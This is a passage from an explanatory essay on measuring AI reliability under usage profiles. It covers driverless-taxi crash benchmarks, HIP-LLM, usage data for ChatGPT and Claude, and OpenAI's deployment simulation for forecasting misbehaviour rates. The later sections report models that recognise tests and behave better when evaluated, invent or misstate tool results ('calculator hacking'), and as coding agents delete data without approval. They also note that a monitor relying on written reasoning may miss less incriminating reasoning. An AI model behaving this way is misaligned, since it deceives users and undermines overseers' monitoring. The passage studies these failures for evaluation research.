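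Even without a full adjustment, one can calculate how large the remaining profile error would have to be to cancel the result. The 86 percent reduction in property claims would disappear only if people driving the latest vehicles on Waymo's roads and at its hours made about a seventh as many claims per mile as the benchmark assumes. The 55 percent reduction in police-reported crashes is less secure because it would disappear if the human rate in those conditions were 45 percent of the benchmark. If Waymo drives more at night and on busier streets than the people in the benchmark, correcting for this would probably increase the reductions, because those conditions tend to be more dangerous for human drivers too.

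Another approach is to compare self-driving cars with human drivers who work in similar conditions. Chen and Shladover compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, supervised self-driving cars, and the driverless fleets of Waymo and Cruise. Like driverless taxis, Uber drivers carry passengers around the city on request, so their usage profile should match theirs better than the average motorist's does.

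All these comparisons need the fleet's mileage, which only some operators publish. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* therefore compares the mix of crash types. If a fleet has 80 percent fewer crashes than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer at intersections, intersections will account for half as large a share of its crashes as of human drivers' crashes. But a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix, so this method cannot show whether a fleet is safer.

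A fleet's profile also changes as it grows. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, so it drove about 15 percent of that total in two months or less. An operator that expands into new areas or longer hours needs to recalculate the human benchmark with its new mileage. Otherwise its crash rate could appear to worsen just because its cars had started driving in more dangerous places.

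## Usage profiles for general-purpose language models, 2023 to 2026

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, has far more varied uses than a driverless taxi fleet. The same model may answer a student's history questions, write a company's software and reply to a shop's customers. Each use has its own usage profile and its own definition of failure, so the model has no single failure rate.

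A developer who builds a product on an existing model relies on the model's record under other conditions, as the Ariane 5 engineers did with Ariane 4's software. But those engineers could have looked up the trajectory of the one new rocket that would use the software. A popular model is used in many products, and its vendor may never learn what most of them do.

### Reliability as a run of successful tasks

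Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adapt the older theory to language models in a method called HIP-LLM. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes the next *n* tasks without a failure under a stated operational profile π. A task may take several prompts, but each starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones, so that the tasks can count as independent. If *p* is the probability of success on one task, then

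$$R(n,\pi)=p^{\,n},\qquad p=\sum_i W_i\sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,s_{ij}$$

The assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. *W*ᵢ is domain *i*'s share of all use, Ωᵢⱼ is subdomain *j*'s share of use within that domain, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the probability of success on tasks in that subdomain. A Python programmer can look up the success probability for one subdomain, while a vendor combines the probabilities for all subdomains.

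HIP-LLM estimates the success probabilities with Bayesian statistics, starting from a prior belief and updating it with test results. A model that handles one kind of coding problem well will probably handle another well too, so when a subdomain has few tests, the method also uses results from other subdomains in the same domain. It treats separate domains as independent.

Assessors seldom agree on one prior, so HIP-LLM accepts a range of priors and produces a range of estimates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads three times in ten. A prior equivalent to α earlier heads and β earlier tails gives an estimated probability of heads of (3 + α)/(10 + α + β). With α and β both equal to 2, this is 0.36. If each can be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate lies between 0.29 and 0.43, so the published range of 0.31 to 0.38 is too narrow.

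Two earlier methods, one by Miller at the AI company Anthropic and one called HiBayES, estimated the statistical uncertainty of benchmark scores. Both assumed that the test questions represented real use. HIP-LLM takes the operational profile as a separate input, as Brown and Lipow's reweighting does.

### Two reading tests and two mixes

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models, which stronger ones have since overtaken, on two sets of programming problems and two sets of reading questions. The share of correct answers was:

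| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Python (MBPP) | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| Data science in Python (DS-1000) | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions (RACE-H) | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |

Without usage data, one paper set the usage shares in proportion to the number of questions in each test, which gave reading 85 percent of use and coding 15 percent. Under this mix, Sonnet 4.5 succeeds on 81 percent of tasks. Swapping the shares would reduce this to 54 percent, and there is no more reason to expect one mix than the other.

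They also varied the mix of the two reading tests. For an extreme mix in each direction, the table's figures give:

| Mix of reading questions | GPT-4o, one task | GPT-4o, ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5, one task | Sonnet 4.5, ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% yes/no, 10% multiple-choice | 87.3% | 0.26 | 89.4% | 0.33 |
| 10% yes/no, 90% multiple-choice | 58.8% | 0.005 | 84.6% | 0.19 |

These mixes are illustrative, and nobody measured them in use. GPT-4o's result changes by 29 percentage points and Sonnet's by 5, because GPT-4o's scores on the two tests are much further apart. GPT-4o's multiple-choice score of 55.2 percent may be wrong. In the paper's text, GPT-4o ranks second overall and every model has a success rate of at least 80 percent, but GPT-4o's scores in the table give 68 percent under the stated usage shares. If the true multiple-choice score is higher, GPT-4o is less sensitive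 to the mix than it appears here.

Raising *p* to the power *n* also assumes that each task is drawn independently from the whole mix. Suppose half of GPT-4o's users ask only yes/no questions and the other half ask only multiple-choice ones. The average success rate is 73 percent, which gives a 4 percent chance of ten successes in a row. But a user in the first group has a 39 percent chance and a user in the second has a 0.3 percent chance, so a randomly chosen user has a 19 percent chance. The average profile of a population therefore does not give the reliability its average member experiences over several tasks.

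To check HIP-LLM itself, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran a simulation with a known success rate of 0.586 and compared the true profile, one with random errors of 20 percent, and one based on the sizes of the data sets. With large samples, HIP-LLM's error was at most 0.0006 using the data set sizes and at least 0.0063 using the true profile. The profile based on data set sizes did better only because its error happened to offset the sampling error, so the simulation provides little evidence of how much a wrong profile matters. For the profile with random errors, the published medians lie outside their own 90 percent interval, which is impossible.

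They also tested the effect of memory by asking 300 yes/no questions in one unbroken session, whose stored history grew to about 200 kilobytes. To represent this effect, they raised the assumed success rate from 0.915 to 0.940 and then 0.945, and the overall estimates rose smoothly. This shows how the method responds to a different average success rate, but not what happens when one failure makes the next more likely.

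### Reliability for a user and a use

Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, argued in November 2026 that reliability is specific to a user and a use. On this view, an assessor should ask how often a specified group of users will experience a specified failure with a fixed version of the service. The users' requirements matter as well as their requests, because the same answer may satisfy one person but not another.

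Zhao's example is an assistant that answers customers' billing questions. The company will accept it only if, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private account details. In the hypothetical result, the estimated failure rate is 1.8 percent but the upper confidence limit is 2.9 percent, so the company should not accept the assistant yet.

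Twelve serious failures in 667 independent conversations would give about these figures. If the proportion stayed the same, about 1,450 conversations would bring the upper limit below 2.5 percent. Many more might be needed if several customers write about the same incident. If conversations fall into groups of *m* and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, 1,450 conversations give about as much information as 520 independent ones.

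### How often a request occurs and how people word it

Zhao separates how often a request occurs from how people express it. Let *P*ᵤ(*d*) be the probability that a user from group *u* makes request *d*, and *K*ᵤ(*x* | *d*) the probability that the user words it as *x*. If *f*(*x*) is the chance that the model fails on that wording, the failure probability is

$$\theta_u=\sum_d P_u(d)\sum_x K_u(x\mid d)\,f(x)$$

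A language model's failure rate can depend on how users phrase their questions, even when they ask the same things. For example, an assistant might fail on 1 percent of billing questions written in full sentences and 10 percent of those written in abbreviations. A company whose customers abbreviate 20 percent of their questions would see a failure rate of 2.8 percent. If its customers abbreviated 80 percent, the rate would be 8.2 percent.

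The wording and format of a prompt can matter a great deal. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only a prompt's format altered the accuracy of one LLaMA model by up to 76 percentage points. This is a worst case, and its effect on real users depends on how often they use the bad formats, which the experiments did not measure.

An assessor could ask a model to paraphrase requests, but would still need evidence that the paraphrases keep the original meaning and that people write that way. Zhao suggests looking at how users edit their own requests. A random sample of real requests already includes users' wordings in the right proportions.

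### Graded outcomes and fallible judges

Dangerously wrong advice should count as a worse failure than an awkward phrase, and people may disagree about whether a refusal is a failure. Suppose one model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, declines 15 percent and gets 5 percent wrong, while another answers 85 percent correctly, declines 2 percent and gets 13 percent wrong. A user who needs an answer every time will prefer the second, but one who can look things up elsewhere may prefer the first.

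Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues that found such a difference in three families of models. Versions trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. People checking the answers missed some of the errors, especially on hard questions.

Companies often use another language model as the oracle, because people cannot read millions of answers. Such judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, or answers from their own model. Even a fairly accurate judge can make a tenfold improvement look like a twofold one. If a judge misses 20 percent of failures and wrongly marks 1 percent of good answers as failures, a true failure rate of 2 percent will appear as 2.6 percent, and a true rate of 0.2 percent will appear as 1.2 percent.

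Zhao recommends having experts check a sample of the judge's decisions and including the judge's errors in the final margin of uncertainty. Agreement among several judges is not enough, because they may share a bias. A company should also record which version of the judge it used, since a new judge can change the measured failure rate of an unchanged service.

### What the companies measure

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, publish most of the evidence on how people use chat assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans up to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of them. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to more than 70 percent of the total, and programming was a small share.

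Claude users have a different profile. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that coding made up 36 percent of its sample. In January 2026, it counted more than 3,000 distinct work tasks among Claude conversations.

Neither profile stays still. In a report of March 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations on its website three months apart:

| Share of conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
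|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |

Anthropic attributes part of the change to student holidays, an increase in casual users, and programmers moving from the website to other products. An assessor who used November's profile in February would have misstated the share of coursework by seven percentage points.

Usage also varies with the day of the week and the time of year. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal conversations rise from about 35 percent of the total on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If tax questions normally make up 0.5 percent of use and the model fails on a tenth of them, they add 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate on an ordinary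 day and 0.4 points on 14 April.

### What privacy and exclusions hide

OpenAI now updates its usage data regularly, and by October 2026 the data ran to September. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, they exclude business accounts and Codex, its coding product, and so probably underrepresent business and technical use. According to OpenAI's earlier description of the method, *Download data and methodology*, they also exclude deleted conversations, banned accounts, people under 18, and users who have opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages. Some of the excluded people may use the assistant quite differently from those included, but outsiders cannot check this.

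To protect privacy, OpenAI's researchers do not read the messages. Software removes personal details, a language model assigns each message to a category, and OpenAI then adds a little random noise to the published totals. This noise matters less than how accurately the messages are categorized. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the 2025 study, notes that OpenAI checked its labels on only 149 conversations. The human checkers' agreement with one another on topics scored 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

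The unit of counting also affects the profile. The 2025 study picked one message from each sampled conversation, while the later data come from sampling all messages equally. OpenAI says this changes some of the reported shares. Suppose half of all conversations are quick questions with one message and half are coding sessions with 40. Coding would be 50 percent of use by the first method and 98 percent by the second.

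For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, so that they would not have to depend on company summaries. In 202,590 conversations, they found uses that OpenAI's categories do not show, including translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category can cover both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice, and a model may be much better at answering one than the other.

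All the participants do paid online tasks and two-thirds are men, so they are not typical of their countries. Their use of ChatGPT also varies widely, with a mean of 162 conversations per participant and a median of 60, so a profile that counts conversations mainly describes the heaviest users.

Researchers without company data often use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of a third-party chatbot agreed to share. It is a poor substitute for a measured profile. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) finds that practical guidance makes up 15 percent of WildChat's Australian conversations and self-expression 17 percent. In OpenAI's 2025 sample, practical guidance made up 28 percent, according to the summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*, and self-expression made up a small share.

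### Use that responds to the model

Users change what they ask a language model as they learn what it can do, whereas Ariane 5's trajectory did not depend on how well its guidance software worked. Users give a better model harder tasks, which can raise the overall failure rate.

Suppose 10 percent of tasks are hard, and a model fails on 20 percent of the hard tasks and 1 percent of the easy ones. Its overall failure rate is 2.9 percent. A new version halves both rates, so the vendor, assuming the same usage profile, forecasts an overall rate of 1.45 percent. If 40 percent of users' tasks are now hard, the overall rate is 4.3 percent. This is about three times the forecast and higher than the old version's rate, even though the new version fails less often on both kinds of task.

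The usage data are consistent with such a response but do not prove it. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is cumulative, so it could only rise. Anthropic's September 2025 report says use changed alongside better models, new product features and a broader group of users, which makes their effects hard to separate. New products can also move some uses out of the measured data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is probably taking technical work away from the accounts it measures.

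Users also learn to word their requests better. In Anthropic's March report, people who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when people were compared within the same narrow task. Two groups with identical task shares can therefore have different failure rates, which would be treated as the result of different wording in Zhao's formula. But people who had little success may have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the comparison. Claude also judged which conversations succeeded.

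An assessor can update the profile after each release, but before a release nobody has records of how people use the new model. Forecasts from recorded traffic have the same limitation, because those requests were sent to an older model.

### Agents and dependent tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its early actions affect what it faces later, so its steps are not independent draws from a profile. Suppose an agent fails on 10 percent of steps after a successful step and 50 percent after a failed one, because it builds on its own mistake. Tests that restart it before every step will measure a failure rate of 10 percent. Over a long job, it will fail on 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 percent, of steps.

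In chat, the user can catch a mistake before it spreads. Anthropic's June report found that the median chat session producing a blog post or article had 13 exchanges, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human prompt. A per-message failure rate measured in chat would be weak evidence of the agent's reliability, even for the same kind of article.

Neither HIP-LLM nor Zhao's proposal covers agents, though Zhao suggests treating a complete job as one demand, which would include the dependence between its steps. The profile must then include the request, the tools, the permissions and the initial state of the computer. The oracle must check the agent's actions as well as its output, because an agent that delivers a correct report may have deleted a file to produce it. Each test also takes much longer, so an assessor can run fewer of them.

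### The case for public benchmarks

Given these difficulties, a public benchmark has advantages. Anyone can repeat it, every model gets the same questions, and its results do not change when the users change. Zhao accepts benchmarks as a way to compare abilities, track progress and notice when a new version is worse at something.

Benchmark scores can sometimes be enough to choose between models without a usage profile. In the HIP-LLM results, Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o mini on all four tests, so it would have the higher average under any mix of them. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each scored higher on two tests, so a buyer choosing between them would need to know the mix. Even the first comparison is somewhat uncertain, because Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini differ by 0.3 percentage points on the thousand data science problems, and each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

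Benchmarks can also supply the success rates that a profile weights, as they do in HIP-LLM. A company could find the share of its requests that resemble each test and calculate its own reliability figure, much as Hamlet and colleagues proposed with data sheets for software components. This works only if the company's requests are about as difficult as the benchmark's questions and the model did not see those questions in training. Benchmark designers often choose hard questions, so a model may do better on a company's routine requests than its score suggests. It may also do worse, because customers will not write as clearly as the people who set the questions.

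## Forecasting a new model's failure rates from recorded conversations, 2025 to 2026

Before releasing a language model, a developer may have millions of recorded conversations with its previous model. OpenAI uses such conversations as a test profile in a method called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with the failure rates measured after release. OpenAI had published an early version in December 2025.

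### Replaying past conversations

Deployment simulation is operational testing with a sample of past use as the profile. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another language model acts as the oracle and checks each reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast failure rate. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

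The messages are a random sample of real ones, so nobody has to estimate the frequencies and wordings in Zhao's formula or the usage shares in HIP-LLM.

Williams and colleagues studied the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

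The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. In April, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts, before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Which rates would rise or fall

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 84 percent of the rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next.

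OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content use hard prompts, selected from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests covered 13 of the changes. The simulation correctly predicted 12 of them (92 percent), and the hard prompts correctly predicted 7 (54 percent).

Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism tests, so the results did not indicate whether the rate would rise or fall. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the hard prompts seven times, which is too small a difference to prove much. But the hard prompts' failure to detect any change in extremism is a real weakness, because the rate of extremism in actual use rose from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

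### Compared with assuming no change

A forecast can have the right direction and still be far from the actual rate. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was 1.5-fold, so for an actual rate of 10 per 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The results for GPT-5.4 included some much larger errors:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
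|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the assumption that every rate would stay the same for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures, so being wrong by a given factor counted more for a common failure than for a rare one. The result therefore depends heavily on the most common kinds. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have had the better average score.

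The simulation forecast 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5 better than the assumption of unchanged rates did, but only 3 of the other 9. That assumption is already nearly right when a rate changes little, but a developer cannot know before the release which rates will change.

### Separating profile error from an unfaithful test

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because people use it differently from GPT-5.2, or because the test environment differs from the real service. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. Write *r*(*X* → *Y*) for the failure rate when model *X* replies in conversations recorded with model *Y*, and *r*(*X*) for the failure rate of *X* in use. Then

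$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}=\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}\times\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures profile error, because only the source of the conversations changes. The second measures the effect of changing only the environment, with conversations taken from the same model's use. The earlier formula for profile error left out the environment's effect by assuming that each operation fails as often in testing as in use.

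Suppose the forecast is 20 failures per 100,000 replies, the rate measured by replaying the new model's own conversations is 40, and the rate in use is 50. The profile error halves the forecast, and the difference between the replay environment and the one in use lowers it by another fifth, so the forecast is 0.4 times the true rate. If the rate in use were 20, the forecast would be correct only because the two errors cancelled.

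For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused the worst errors, including a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, which they have since corrected, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that served ChatGPT. Without the errors from the test environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

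Profile error may still matter for language models in other cases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 appeared a few months apart in the same product, so people had little reason to use them very differently. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same forecasting accuracy when a new model can do something its predecessor could not.

A developer can measure the environment's effect on the old model before releasing the new one, and could try to use it to correct the forecast. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 and its actual rate was 56.0. Raising GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. But for sexual content, the same method lowers the forecast from 92 to 81, farther from the actual rate of 110. The correction is unreliable because the environment does not affect both models equally.

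### Changes while one model is in use

Failure rates also varied from week to week during a single model's deployment. Across the kinds of misbehaviour, the median variation was larger than the median change between successive models, although the largest changes occurred between models. Shifts in what people asked could explain the weekly variation, but so could OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions.

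Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and later concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. However, a sample from a short period can be skewed by a passing event, such as April's rush of tax questions.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The formula for θ assumes that a program treats an input the same way whether it comes from a tester or a customer. A language model may recognise a test from its content and behave differently. OpenAI reports that such awareness has affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.

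Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of the requests it takes to be real and 0.1 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99 percent of tests and mistakes 5 percent of real requests for tests, its failure rate is 0.11 percent in testing and 0.96 percent in real use. Matching the topics of the tests to those of real use would not correct this error as long as the model could still recognise the tests.

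To see how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified as tests 98.9 to 100 percent of conversations from ordinary evaluations, 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. The evaluations were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

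A model that can identify a test when asked may not have thought about it while replying. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation. Such statements appeared in 0.018 percent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of conversations from two groups of alignment evaluations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. So replaying real conversations removed most of the clues that GPT-5.2 was being tested, though a model could recognise a test without writing it down.

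### Simulating an agent's tools

Testing an agent with real tools could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, such as deleted files or leaked data. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

A judge then tried to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

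Runs can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate, so comparing rates is better evidence. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own recorded tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in actual use.

### Public conversations as a substitute profile

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private conversations. To test how well outside researchers could forecast failure rates without them, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were also correct 63.9 percent of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

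*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95 percent of WildChat forecasts for five OpenAI models were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts are too imprecise to show that a model meets a particular limit, but they can distinguish common misbehaviour from rare because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude.

Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about tools. Their errors were about 37 times as large for these as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. If WildChat contains hardly any long tasks that use tools, reweighting it cannot supply them, just as Brown and Lipow's method cannot give a failure rate for a class of inputs that nobody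 tested.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. OpenAI's graders judge some kinds of misbehaviour partly from that reasoning. For these kinds, hiding it raised the average WildChat error from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Anyone can use a public profile to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly reflect common problems such as made-up facts. If so, their agreement is little evidence about the rare, severe failures that Petri is meant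 to find.

### What a forecast can miss

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, business accounts, software that calls the models directly, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files. If conversations with attachments made up 10 percent of use and failed five times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate would be 1.4 times the forecast. Checking the forecast after release would not reveal the error, because the measurements leave out the same conversations.

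The check cannot reveal a consistent grading error either. The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, so the two can agree perfectly even if the grader's false alarms make a real improvement look much smaller than it is.

The simulation also generates only one new reply per conversation, and the old model wrote the earlier ones, so it misses failures that develop over several exchanges with the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

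Rare failures take far more conversations to detect. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one failure in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as in importance sampling. But if a failure depends on a new feature, the old conversations may never trigger it, however OpenAI samples them.

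A grader can't count a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has defined, so OpenAI also searches the simulated replies for new kinds. This search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, although the researchers established this only afterwards. A search of 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that no new kind occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000. They assume that the search catches anything that appears at least ten times, but their only evidence for this comes from one fairly common misbehaviour.

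### Later use by OpenAI and Nubank

OpenAI has used deployment simulation in several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that by July OpenAI had changed the method too much to compare its April forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real failure rates.

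The July card reports that the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's behaviour in its own conversations with a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for other misbehaviour. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the simulation indicated that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored actual internal use.

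In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. Newer models may therefore recognise replayed tasks as tests more easily than GPT-5.2 did.

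When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Part of that difference could come from the monitor, which relies on the model's written reasoning, because the same card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer service agents in simulated conversations with artificial tool responses. The bank aims only to catch faults before customers meet them and does not expect the simulation to reproduce real use exactly. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a wrongly configured server. A batch of 100 independent conversations will almost certainly include a fault that affects one conversation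 in ten, but about 90 percent of such batches will miss a fault that affects one in 1,000. Nubank still bases its release decisions on results with real customers.
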